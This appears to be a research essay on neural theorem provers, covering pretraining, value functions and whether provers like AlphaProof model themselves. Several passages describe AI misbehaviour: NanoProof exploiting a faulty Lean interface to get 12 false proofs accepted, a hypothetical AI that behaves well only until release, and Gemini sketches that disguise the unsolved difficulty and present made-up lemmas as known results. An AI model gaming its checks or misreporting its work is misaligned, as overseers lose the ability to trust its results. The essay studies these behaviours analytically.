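Pretraining is not the only possible explanation for the gap between NanoProof's 50.8% and BFS-Prover-V2's 86.1%. BFS-Prover-V2's larger network has 32 times as many parameters as NanoProof's, and it trained on about 30 times as many formal statements. Its developers ran about 10 million searches in each round of training. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining even a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took about 2,000 times as much computation as the whole NanoProof project.

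A prover's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. *REAL-Prover* (2025) explains that developers of tree-search provers often give the budget as the number of searches, times the tactics tried in each state, times the states expanded in each search. The first BFS-Prover scored 70.8% with a budget of 2,048 × 2 × 600, so it could expand up to 1.2 million states per problem. NanoProof ran at most 8,192 simulations per problem. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes whole proofs. With no change in pretraining, the model's score rose from 30.0% with its single most likely proof to 50.0% with 65,536 attempts.

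DeepSeek-Prover started from a pretrained language model and has seven times as many parameters as NanoProof, but its best total, 52.0%, is only about a point higher. Scores for provers based on language models then rose from 52.0% to 99.6% in little more than a year. Better pretrained models probably account for some of that progress, but so do reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and larger searches.

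Provers also differ in how they write proofs. One MiniF2F problem defines a function f on the integers by f(n) = n − 3 when n is at least 1,000, and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise. The task is to prove that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 did this with a single tactic, which tells Lean to simplify using the two rules. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a later whole-proof model, is much larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it wrote more than 2,000 lines of small calculations. Xin and colleagues, who built BFS-Prover-V2, credit its short proofs to its step-by-step interaction with Lean.

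*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that every prover it tested scored lower on a corrected version of the miniF2F benchmark, mainly because some of the original translations had made problems easier. Kripner and Straka also warn that the text used to pretrain Qwen2.5 is not public, so nobody can check whether it contained the test problems.

Provers with similarly high scores on MiniF2F can also differ widely in ability. Pythagoras-Prover, an open prover with 32 billion parameters, solved 93.0% of MiniF2F's test problems, not far below Seed-Prover. But it solved only 93 of the 672 university-level contest problems in PutnamBench (Cohen and Giunchiglia, 2026, *Pythagoras-Prover*), while Seed-Prover had solved 331 of 657 on an earlier version. A test of pretraining should therefore include problems harder than MiniF2F's.

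### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change the pretraining and keep everything else the same. NanoProof is a good basis for it, since Kripner and Straka have released the data, code and weights. Researchers could train networks of the same design and size from five different starting points:

| Pretraining | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the prover needs any text beyond Mathlib |
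| 10 billion tokens of computer-generated formal proofs | Whether practice with formal structure is enough |
| 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code | NanoProof's current recipe |
| The same amount, without passages about people or AI | Whether knowledge of people or AI helps |
| 10 billion tokens of general web text | Whether breadth can replace mathematical content |

All five would then train on the same Mathlib steps and formal statements, with the same amount of reinforcement learning. At test time they would use the same version of Lean, the same search settings and the same number of attempts. The researchers would need to remove the test problems from all the training text.

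They would also need to test the provers repeatedly during reinforcement learning. If the scores started far apart but later converged, as in geometry, pretraining would mainly save time. If a gap remained after all five had stopped improving, pretraining would be providing something that this amount of practice in Lean could not. The network with no pretraining might at first find too few proofs to learn from, so all five should start with the same easy statements.

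MiniF2F's test half is too small to measure the effect of pretraining precisely. It has 244 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of problems alone, which is half the gain that pretraining gave GPT-f's smaller network. Several thousand held-out Mathlib theorems would give a more precise result, and a set of Olympiad problems would show whether that result also holds for harder mathematics.

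Three runs from each starting point would take about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, one sixth of Kripner and Straka's estimate for training HyperTree Proof Search. The experiment is therefore feasible at NanoProof's size. But pretraining helped GPT-f's larger network almost twice as much as its smaller one, so the answer could differ for a network as large as AlphaProof's. Researchers would have to repeat at least the most informative comparisons with a larger network and a longer run of reinforcement learning.

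## Whether the prover represents itself

AlphaProof's network may have learned something about AI systems from its pretraining text, but it may not need any of that to prove theorems. Whether the prover represents itself also depends on what "represents itself" means. The phrase could refer to a prediction of how long a proof will be, or to an AI system's knowledge that its developers are testing it.

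### Three kinds of self-representation

An ability estimate is a quantity whose correct value depends on how good a particular solver is. GPT-f, OpenAI's prover for Metamath, makes such estimates. After each search, Polu and Sutskever labeled every goal it visited P if the prover had proved it and N if it had not, then trained the network to predict the label. The probability the network gives to P estimates how likely GPT-f is to prove the goal. A better prover would prove more goals, so its correct estimates would be higher.

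A system has an explicit self-model if it internally represents itself as an object with properties and can use that representation when reasoning about itself. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman) describes an agent for high-stakes medical decisions that comes close to having one. The agent holds incomplete descriptions of its own problem-solving performance and uses them to decide how much more effort to spend on a problem before acting.

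Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A chatbot shows this awareness if it works out from artificial details in a task that it is an AI model and that its developers are probably testing it.

A system can have one of these without the others. GPT-f could predict its Ps and Ns perfectly without representing GPT-f as an object, just as a list of a cyclist's journey times depends on the cyclist's fitness without mentioning the cyclist. The medical agent can use a description of its own performance without knowing that it is a computer program.

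The difference between needing a representation, having it and using it also matters. A system needs a representation if it cannot do its task well without it. It has the representation if its internal activity contains the information, and uses the representation if changing that information changes what the system does.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a network trained on chess games had information about the players' skill. The network, which had 50 million parameters, was trained to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million human games. The lists did not include the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right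 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The network also used this information. Karvonen next changed the network's activations by adding a vector that pointed from low skill to high skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Subtracting the vector in ordinary games lowered the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

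However, a network doesn't need to estimate players' skill to play good chess. This network's task was to predict what many different people would play, which rewards estimating their skill because weak players make different moves from strong ones. Looking for the best move doesn't reward estimating skill in the same way.

### Why the task does not require a self-model

There is a simple argument that a prover like AlphaProof needs no representation of itself. The network's input is a list of goals, Lean's response to a tactic does not depend on who wrote it, and the reward depends only on the checked proof. The best next tactic should therefore depend only on the goals.

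To make this precise, let d(s) be the depth of the shallowest proof of a state s, and let L(s, a) be the states that Lean returns after tactic a. Then

d(s) = min over a of [1 + max over s′ in L(s, a) of d(s′)]

where the maximum is 0 if no goals remain. Take the state h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p, and allow only the tactics from the two earlier proofs of this theorem. Starting with `constructor` leaves two goals of depth 1, for a total depth of 2. Starting with `cases h` leaves one goal of depth 2, for a total of 3. The best tactic is `constructor`.

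The formula refers to goals, tactics and Lean, but not to a solver. A prover that always chose the tactic with the lowest total would earn the highest possible reward, and it would not need an estimate of its own ability, a self-model or situational awareness to do this.

The premise about the input is very nearly true, but goals can carry traces of whoever produced them. AlphaProof uses variable names such as `and'`, so a state from the middle of one of its proofs may look different from a state in a human proof. The network trains on both kinds of state, and distinguishing them would help it predict the next tactic, so training could produce an internal feature that separates them. That feature would not have to identify either kind as the network's own.

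Kripner and Straka randomly rename and reorder the hypotheses in NanoProof's own proofs before training it on them. This hides some of these traces, but the new names could themselves become a clue if they look unlike Mathlib's.

The premise about Lean holds because Lean runs the same code whoever submits the tactic. A slow tactic might exceed a time limit on one computer and finish on another, but the computers cause that difference. The premise also holds when the interface is faulty. The interface that accepted NanoProof's 12 false proofs would have accepted the same tactics from any other prover, or from a person.

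The reward for a given proof is the same no matter which prover found it or how long the search took. If the reward also penalized computing time, it would depend on the prover, since one prover might need ten simulations to find a proof that takes another ten thousand.

The depth of the shallowest proof depends on which tactics the rules allow. If tactics could be any length, a prover could write any proof as a single `exact` tactic, so every provable theorem would have a depth of 1. NanoProof limits each tactic to 24 tokens. Given such a limit and fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib, the shallowest depth is a purely mathematical fact.

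The argument therefore works for an ideal prover. But the formula assumes that the prover will also choose the best tactic at every later step, which no real prover does. A real prover may do better with a tactic that leaves a longer proof if it is more likely to find that proof than the shorter one.

### What the value function estimates

The value function is the part of AlphaProof that most plausibly represents the solver. A value function can estimate two different things, and Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, distinguish them in describing AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero. One is v\*(s), the result of the game from position s if both sides play perfectly. The other is the expected result if a particular policy p chooses all the remaining moves:

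vᵖ(s) = E[z | s, moves chosen by p]

Here z is the final result and E is the average over possible games. Silver and colleagues wanted v\* but could not calculate it for Go, so they trained a network to predict vᵖ for their strongest policy and treated this as an approximation of v\*.

For a prover, the value under perfect play is minus the depth of the shallowest proof, while the value under a given policy is minus the average depth of the proof that a prover following that policy will find. These two values can differ widely.

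Suppose a state allows two tactics, A and B. After A, the rest of the proof takes three tactics if the prover notices an unusual substitution and 13 if it does not. After B, the rest is routine and takes six. A stronger prover notices the substitution 90% of the time, so its average after A is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4. A weaker prover notices it 20% of the time, for an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 13 = 11. With the first tactic included, the expected depths are:

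| | Perfect play | Stronger prover | Weaker prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with A | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Starting with B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Better choice | A | A | B |

If each prover makes its better choice, the same state has a value of −4 under perfect play, −5 for the stronger prover and −7 for the weaker one. The best tactic changes too. For a prover that makes mistakes, the best choice depends on the goals and on the mistakes it tends to make.

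This is a serious objection to the claim that only the goals matter, but it doesn't show that a prover needs a self-model. For any one prover, each state has a single correct value. The network can learn the usual depth of each kind of goal without representing the prover's skill separately. Each training example pairs a state with a number, and the network can fit these examples the same way whether the number describes this prover, another prover or a person.

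To separate the two ideas, suppose the stronger prover kept its value function but used the weaker prover's policy. AlphaProof computes both with one network, so this would require two. The value function would still estimate −5 for A, which AlphaProof's search formula turns into a score of 0.961, compared with 0.941 for B. The search would therefore start with A. But the correct value for A under the new combination is −12, which would give a score of only 0.895.

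Changing the prover's policy has made the value function wrong, even though the goals, Lean and the mathematics are unchanged. The value function must therefore have been estimating the prover's ability. It has no input that could specify the new policy, so it would have to learn the new values from the new prover's proofs.

Other value functions do take the policy's parameters as an input. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) trains functions of the form V(s, θ), where s is the state and θ stands for all the policy's parameters. A single function can evaluate many policies, including ones it has not seen in training. It could handle a change of policy because it would receive the new parameters along with the state.

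V(s, θ) is much closer to an explicit model of the solver than AlphaProof's value function is, although it could evaluate a policy without representing that policy as part of the same system. It would also be hard to build for a network as large as AlphaProof's. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) reviews work in this area and notes that using many raw parameters as input can worsen performance.

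AlphaGo combined one policy with another policy's value function. Its search proposed moves with a network trained to imitate human experts, but evaluated positions with a network trained on games played by a stronger policy. The stronger policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the imitation network proposed moves, presumably because people consider a more varied set of good moves. For evaluating positions, the value network based on the stronger policy worked better.

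So a search can benefit from a value function that does not match the policy proposing its moves. With search, AlphaGo played much better than either policy alone, so the stronger policy's results were probably a better guide to what AlphaGo could achieve. They were also closer to perfect play. The experiment can't separate these two explanations for the benefit.

### Whose proofs the values describe

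NanoProof's value function learns first from human proofs and later mainly from proofs the prover has found. The inputs and the form of the targets stay the same, and no label marks the new proofs as the prover's own. The function shifts from estimating the length of human proofs to that of the prover's proofs because the numbers in its training data change.

The change is also incomplete, because a tenth of the later examples still come from Mathlib. Suppose the network cannot distinguish certain states in human proofs from similar states in the prover's, and the human proofs have a depth of 3 while the prover's have a depth of 8. With these proportions, its best estimate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, which is correct for neither.

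Training only on completed proofs causes a larger distortion, because failed attempts then don't affect the value function. If a prover succeeds on one goal in 1% of attempts, with a proof of depth 4, and on another in 99% of attempts, with a proof of depth 6, the value function should learn to give them −4 and −6. It therefore ranks the first goal higher, even though the prover almost never proves it.

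Learning only from successful searches can make a weaker prover look stronger than a better one. Suppose that for some goal, the weaker prover finds a proof of depth 3 in half of its attempts and otherwise fails. The stronger prover finds the same proof in half of its attempts and a proof of depth 13 in the rest. It always succeeds, but its proofs have an average depth of 8, while the weaker prover's average is 3. So if AlphaProof learns only from successful searches, as it appears to, its value function estimates the prover's ability without accounting for how often the prover succeeds.

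GPT-f's value function does not have this gap, because it also learns from unproved goals. After two rounds of further training, the network with 700 million parameters proved 47.2% of the held-out theorems with the value function and 43.2% without it. GPT-f therefore had an ability estimate that helped its search, though it could prove many theorems without one. REAP did almost as well with its value estimates turned off, so a prover does not always need an ability estimate.

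A network's ordinary predictions can also be used to estimate its ability. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) measures "theorem surprise", which is how unlikely a theorem's wording is under a prover's language model. The idea is that provers do better on statements that resemble their training data. In the experiments, software rewrites a problem in several ways and gives the prover the original and the seven least surprising versions. Ranking the versions by surprise takes much less compute than measuring the success rate on each one through full proof attempts.

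Two provers with different training would rank the same versions differently, so theorem surprise depends on the solver. But theorem surprise comes from the probabilities of words in a mathematical statement, and the network doesn't have to represent itself to produce them. AlphaProof's value output could use something similar, since it shares a network with the policy. Internal signs that the policy has a familiar tactic available might help it predict a short proof.

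### Limited computation

The best use of a limited search also depends on the prover. Suppose a prover has 50 simulations left and can pursue one of two lines. The first has a 40% chance of producing a proof within 20 simulations, and if it hasn't by then, it never will. The second is certain to produce a proof, but only after 100 simulations. The prover should follow the first line, but if it had 100 simulations left, it should follow the second. A prover that needed only 50 simulations for the second line should choose that line in both cases.

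Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied such choices in the late 1980s under the name metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. They treated each computation as an action whose value is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus what is lost by the delay. A program that chose its computations this way would need some information about how well its own computations work.

The information could consist entirely of ability estimates, such as the 40% and the 100 simulations in the example. The program would not have to represent itself as an object with other properties, or know that it was an AI system. The medical agent described by Horvitz and colleagues has more self-knowledge, but its designers built it in.

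AlphaProof also handles part of the problem without any such calculation. The visit counts in its search formula make the search respond to its own lack of progress, though they don't describe the prover's abilities in general.

Training can also adapt the network to limits it does not represent. NanoProof's training searches are short, so it mostly trains on proofs that a short search can find. Its tactics and values should come to suit such searches, even though the network's input does not include the search budget. Without that input, the network cannot adjust to a different budget, such as the one in the final test, which was eight times as large.

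A prover might well perform better if it had information about its own speed and how much computation it has left. The objection from limited computation therefore gives designers a reason to add some self-knowledge, but AlphaProof's results show that a prover can solve Olympiad problems with very little.

### Models of the thing controlled

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a well-known theorem from control theory. Under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. If the prover is a good regulator, the theorem may seem to imply that it must contain a model of itself.

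But the theorem is about the system being controlled. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, so its settings correspond to the states of the room and need not correspond to anything about the thermostat itself. Conant and Ashby similarly say that the brain must model its environment to regulate successfully.

A prover acts on proof states, and Lean determines how they change. If the theorem applies at all, it suggests that the prover should reflect the structure of the goals and Lean's responses to tactics. The theorem would require a model of the prover only in a component that regulates the prover, such as one that chooses its training problems.

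A model can predict Lean's next response well and still guide a search poorly. *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (Choudhary, 2026) trained a model to predict an internal representation of the state that follows a tactic, then used it to decide which new states to explore first. In a test of ranking states from the same theorem, the model put the correct one first 50.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a model trained with a different method. But in searches it solved an average of 282 of 987 theorems, while a search that followed the preferences of the network that proposed the tactics solved 308.

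One possible reason is that this network must also write the later steps, so its preferences may partly reflect which proofs it can complete. But predicting a single step leaves out much of the mathematics that determines whether a goal has a short proof. The experiment shows that a search needs information beyond the next state, but not that this information is about the solver.

### Theorems about the prover

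Lean can express statements about computer programs, so a theorem could describe the prover itself. Someone could define a program P in Lean with the same instructions and weights as AlphaProof, then ask AlphaProof to prove that P stops within a certain number of steps on a given input.

To prove this, AlphaProof would have to reason about P, but it would not have to recognize P as itself. Lean would accept the same proof from a person or another prover. Similarly, a doctor can correctly interpret an unlabeled X-ray of their own lungs without knowing whose lungs they are.

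In practice, the description would be too long for the network to read in full because it would contain billions of weights. Lean could use the name P in place of the full definition, but the network would then receive only the name until a tactic expanded it. A theorem about a small part of AlphaProof, such as its search formula, would be much more manageable.

A stranger case is a statement G equivalent to "P will not find a valid Lean proof of G within a million steps." Logicians have standard methods for constructing statements that refer to themselves. If P found such a proof, G would be false, and running P for a million steps would be enough to prove that. Both G and its negation would then be provable in Lean, so if Lean's logic is consistent, P will not find a proof of G within the limit.

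G is therefore true, and another prover could prove it by working through P's million steps in Lean. P could do the same with more time. Success within the limit does depend here on which prover makes the attempt. But Lean would accept the same proof from any prover, and recognizing itself in the statement would not help P find one in time, so even for G the prover does not need to recognize itself.

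### What the network has and uses

None of these arguments rules out a self-model in the network. Training can produce representations that a task does not require, and finding them requires examining the network's internal activity.

Several researchers have done this for chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes linear probes for many human chess concepts, including 116 written for the project, using positions from 100,000 games. It also examines how well the concepts predict AlphaZero's value function. But it defines a concept as a function of the network's input, the chess position. This method can find a concept such as a lead in pawns, but not one such as "how well this program plays endgames", because the program's skill is not part of the position.

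*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program similar to AlphaZero, represents future moves. The researchers turned off Leela's external search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. On difficult puzzles that Leela solved correctly, a probe identified the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

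They also tested whether Leela used this information, with a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, but replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in one layer for the square where a piece would land two turns later, the odds of the correct first move fell by enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares not directly involved would have lowered it only to about 37%.

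These results don't show whether the activations represent what Leela itself will do next or the best move in the position, because on puzzles that Leela solves, the two are usually the same. Researchers could separate them by using positions where Leela's next move is good but its later one is a mistake. If the activations indicated the mistaken move rather than the best one, they would be predicting Leela's behavior rather than representing the position.

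*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines. Since Leela will play at most one of these lines, this looks more like analyzing a position than predicting its own behavior. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a move it represents internally does not always determine the move it plays.

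Research on the internals of theorem provers has so far focused on mathematics and style. *Ablation and the Meno* (2026) compares proofs by the activations they produce in Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter language model. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) uses linear probes to look for signs of that axiom in small networks trained on Lean statements and proofs.

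Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, also changed the activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between prompts with and without an explanation in ordinary language, using about 7,400 pairs. Adding this difference to the activations of one prover, InternLM2.5-StepProver, raised its score on MiniF2F from 48.2% to 66.4%. This is good evidence that the prover can use an internal direction related to informal reasoning, but it is not evidence either way about whether the prover represents itself.

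NanoProof would suit a more direct test because its weights are public. Researchers could train one copy mainly on algebra and another mainly on number theory, so that their strengths differ, and record how often each copy proves each of several thousand new goals. They could then train probes to predict these results from each copy's activations.

If the algebra prover's activations predicted only which goals were hard for both copies, they would show that it had information about mathematical difficulty. To show that it had information about its own ability, its activations would have to predict its successes better than the number-theory prover's activations predicted those same successes. The most informative goals would be those that only one copy could prove. A probe on a network with random weights would provide a baseline, as in Karvonen's experiment.

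Researchers could then test whether the prover used the information by adding the direction associated with success to the activations. They would check whether the value function predicted shorter proofs and whether the choice of tactics changed as it does for easier goals. If the outputs stayed the same, the network might have the information without using it.

Finding an explicit self-model would require a stronger test. Researchers could stop the prover from using `nlinarith`, Lean's automatic procedure for inequalities, and retrain the value function on a few algebra problems affected by the change. If the network represented "this prover can no longer use `nlinarith`" as a general fact, it should then also predict longer proofs for affected problems in other subjects, whereas a network with many separate associations would have to relearn them one subject at a time. But ordinary generalization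 could also produce longer predictions in other subjects, because problems that call for the same tactic often look alike.

Situational awareness would be even harder to establish. A probe could probably distinguish the prover's own proofs from Mathlib's by their style, but this would not show that the network connected either style with itself. Researchers would also need evidence of a link, for example, between its representation of its own proofs and a concept of AI provers learned from pretraining text. Finding nothing would not be conclusive either, since the network might encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

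### Why designers might prefer a prover without self-knowledge

Designers may have reason to want a prover that knows little about people or itself. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for more work on advanced AI that does not model humans. They give theorem proving as an example of a well-specified task that does not depend on people.

One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that people can audit a system's work more reliably when the system doesn't have a good model of them. If an AI system designs a transit network for a new city and has a good model of the people who will judge it, it may produce a design that looks good to them but works badly. A design that looks good is more likely to be good if the system has learned only about transit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied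 the subject than of students who studied past exams.

They also worry about programming errors. A faulty system could use detailed knowledge of people to deceive them or hide what it was doing. If it knew only about puzzles, it would have less knowledge it could use this way.

That argument is about models of humans, but a similar one applies to self-knowledge. A system that knew it was in training could plan to behave well only until its developers released it, but a prover that lacked the concepts of training and release could not.

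Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human knowledge has drawbacks. Someone has to turn what people want into a precise task, which is difficult without understanding people. AlphaProof leaves most of this work to Gemini. Kumar and Garrabrant add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, so a prover trained on problems people chose is not completely isolated from human concerns.

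A prover can also exploit mistakes in its environment without self-knowledge. NanoProof found 12 false proofs that its interface to Lean accepted. Its search tried many tactics and kept those that seemed to work, which did not require it to represent what the interface was or that anyone was checking.

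## Where the prover's abilities are tracked from outside

During training, AlphaProof's matchmaker chooses which statements the prover attempts and how long each search may run. A statement that is too hard early in training may be good practice later, so the right choice depends on what the prover can do at the time. The matchmaker gets this information from a record of past attempts, which it keeps outside the prover's network. Gemini has a similar role in AlphaProof Nexus, where it decides which parts of a proof to give to AlphaProof and what to do when AlphaProof fails.

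### How the matchmaker chooses problems

Hubert and colleagues list four weights for the main training run, one for each category of statement. They give the names and numbers but not the rules behind them. The weights presumably set how likely the matchmaker is to pick a statement. The table applies them to an invented pool of a million statements.

| Category | Weight | Statements in the pool | Share of attempts |
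|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 1.0 | 100,000 | 76.7% |
| Undecided | 0.1 | 300,000 | 23.0% |
| Fully proved | 0.001 | 400,000 | 0.3% |
| Disproved | 0 | 200,000 | 0% |

In this example, a tenth of the statements receive three quarters of the attempts.

Two other settings, `trust_count` (8) and `trust_count_proved` (12), hint at how the matchmaker sorts statements. The likeliest reading is that it uses a statement's record only after eight attempts. A statement that the prover has neither proved nor disproved by then would count as undecided, and one that it has proved 12 times would count as fully proved. The interesting statements would be those with too few attempts to judge and those that the prover proves only some of the time.

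With counts this small, the matchmaker will sometimes misclassify a problem. If the prover can prove a statement in 10% of its attempts, it has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of failing eight times in a row. The matchmaker would then treat a useful practice problem as undecided. It would still pick the problem occasionally, because the weight is 0.1 rather than 0, and a later success could correct the mistake.

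The record can also go out of date, since old failures came from a weaker version of the prover. Giving fully proved statements a small weight makes sense because an occasional repeat shows whether the prover can still prove them, and may produce a shorter proof. A disproved statement is false, so no later attempt could prove it.

### How the search budget grows

The prover's first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations. Each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000, so the budget after n failures is

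min(250 × 1.17ⁿ, 16,000)

| Failures so far | Simulations in the next attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 5 | 548 |
| 10 | 1,202 |
| 14 | 2,252 |
| 20 | 5,776 |
| 26 | 14,817 |
| 27 | 16,000 |

The cap is 64 times the starting budget, and log 64 / log 1.17 is about 26.5, so the budget reaches the cap after 27 failures. By then the prover has run about 100,500 simulations on the statement.

A larger budget also changes which tactics the prover can try. AlphaProof probably samples a second round of six tactics for a state only after visiting it 2,155 times, and a search cannot visit a state more often than it has simulations. The prover would therefore have to fail on a statement 14 times before a search had enough simulations for a second round, even at the starting state. Until then, new tactics for that state can come only from fresh sampling in the next attempt or from changes in the network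 between attempts.

Those changes are a good reason to raise the budget slowly. Between attempts at a hard statement, the network learns from proofs of other statements, so a short search may succeed where an earlier one failed.

Test-time reinforcement learning uses more aggressive settings. The budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles with each failure, with no cap listed, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures. By the end of the first search at 16,000, the prover has used 31,875 simulations on the statement, compared with about 116,500 in the main run. The trust count is also lower, at 5.

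### Whether the record is a model of the prover

The matchmaker's counts are estimates of the prover's ability, since two provers that had attempted the same statements would have different records, but they are very limited. Each statement is recorded separately, so the counts give no information about statements the prover has not attempted, and every new statement gets 250 simulations regardless of difficulty. The counts also can't be used to predict what would happen if the prover lost access to a particular tactic. The record has entries only for statements and none for the prover, so it is far from an explicit self-model.

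Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators is more relevant to the matchmaker than to the prover, because the matchmaker regulates the prover's training. But the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and nothing suggests that a handful of counts and fixed weights is the best way to choose practice problems. A matchmaker that could predict the prover's success on untried statements would probably do better, and it would come much closer to having a model of the prover.

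The prover's network almost certainly does not read the record, since NanoProof's network, which follows the same design, has no input for one. The record determines which statement the prover receives and when the search stops.

If DeepMind replaced the record with one from a different prover, the network, with its weights unchanged, would still give every tactic the same probability in any given proof state. But its later training would probably suffer, because many of the practice problems would be too easy or too hard. Once training is over, DeepMind could delete the record, since a search with fixed weights doesn't use it.

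### AlphaProof as a tool for Gemini

AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues described in May 2026, works on proof sketches. A sketch is a Lean file that contains the theorem and a partial proof, with `sorry` in place of each missing part. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the sketch, and Lean checks it after every edit. The developers built four agents on this plan:

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares sketches among copies of Gemini |
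|---|---|---|
| A, the basic agent | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D, the full-featured agent | Yes | Yes |

In agent A, each copy of Gemini works alone in a series of episodes. If a `sorry` remains at the end of an episode, Gemini adds a comment to the proof file about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file. The file is its only memory of earlier episodes. A separate program, SafeVerify, checks that the agent has not changed the theorem or added an axiom that makes the theorem easier to prove.

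Agent B can also send unproved goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a message that it failed. Proofs go directly into the sketch. A disproof is useful too, because it means Gemini's plan relied on something false.

Agent C keeps a shared collection of sketches and develops the promising ones further. Lean cannot rate an unfinished proof, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks up to seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and original they are. Software converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The agent then considers the 64 highest-rated sketches and favors those with a high value of

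q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

Here q is the sketch's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is how many times the agent has already chosen it, and V is how many times the agent has chosen any of the 64. Suppose V is 100. The top-rated sketch, chosen 19 times, scores 1 + 2/20 = 1.10. A sketch with a rating of 0.5 that the agent has chosen only twice scores 0.5 + 2/3 = 1.17, so the agent prefers it. AlphaProof's search balances promising and rarely tried tactics in much the same way, but this agent chooses between whole plans.

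Agent D combines both additions. It also stores AlphaProof's results, so if two copies of Gemini need the same goal, AlphaProof has to prove or disprove it only once. This is a second record of the prover's results kept outside the prover. Like the matchmaker's record, it is specific to each statement, so a goal with a slightly different hypothesis counts as new.

AlphaProof usually gets 400 simulations per goal in Nexus, the number the matchmaker would allow after three failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not use test-time reinforcement learning because they preferred to use the computation for Gemini. Gemini can call AlphaProof up to five times in an episode and make up to 90 edits.

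### The proof of Erdős problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues present an episode in which agent D solved Erdős problem 125. The problem concerns the lower density of the set of sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4.

Gemini reasoned for about five minutes and concluded that the lower density is zero. It wrote a sketch with four lemmas and sent them to AlphaProof. Ten minutes later, AlphaProof had proved three of them, which, judging by their names, were bounds on the sizes of the sets. It had not proved the fourth, which was the claim that the lower density is zero and so contained the main difficulty of the problem.

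Gemini then called this lemma "too monolithic" and proposed dividing it. The idea was to find powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, and to show that the sums leave a large gap just below them.

For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest suitable a below 243 is 121, which is 11111 in base 3. The largest suitable b below 256 is 85, which is 1111 in base 4. These add up to 206, and any larger a or b makes the sum at least 243, so none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum.

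When a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both close to a number N, the sums stop near N/2 + N/3 and leave about the last sixth of the numbers below N empty. One such gap does not make the lower density zero, so the full proof uses these near-coincidences repeatedly to show that the set becomes thinner and thinner.

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the division as producing three simpler lemmas. The edit they print adds two lemmas, one for the existence of suitable powers and one describing the gap. The third is the original lemma, which now only has to follow from these two. After a few more edits, Gemini called AlphaProof again, and AlphaProof proved all three within three minutes.

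### What Gemini represents about AlphaProof

In this episode, Gemini represented AlphaProof explicitly. It referred to AlphaProof by name, noted which lemma AlphaProof had failed to prove, and gave a reason for the failure. It acted on that reason, and AlphaProof was able to prove the new lemmas. The matchmaker, by contrast, only adjusts numbers after a failure. It does not explain the failure and cannot make the problem easier.

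The episode is weaker evidence that Gemini could predict AlphaProof's limits. Gemini sent the lemma to AlphaProof and called it too monolithic only after AlphaProof had failed on it.

In Gemini's instructions, the developers also described AlphaProof as a tool for mathematically straightforward steps. They told Gemini to divide proofs into simple goals, remove irrelevant hypotheses and call AlphaProof often, and in some prompts they specifically suggested decomposing unsolved goals. Much of the relevant knowledge about AlphaProof was therefore already in the instructions, and Gemini may have been following the developers' advice more than drawing its own conclusions.

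The agent's failures suggest that it often applied this knowledge badly. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best sketches for a sample of unsolved problems, they often found the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The agent did this despite explicit instructions not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that Gemini had made up but described as known results. In both cases the missing step was hard, so the sketch left AlphaProof with a goal it had little chance of proving.

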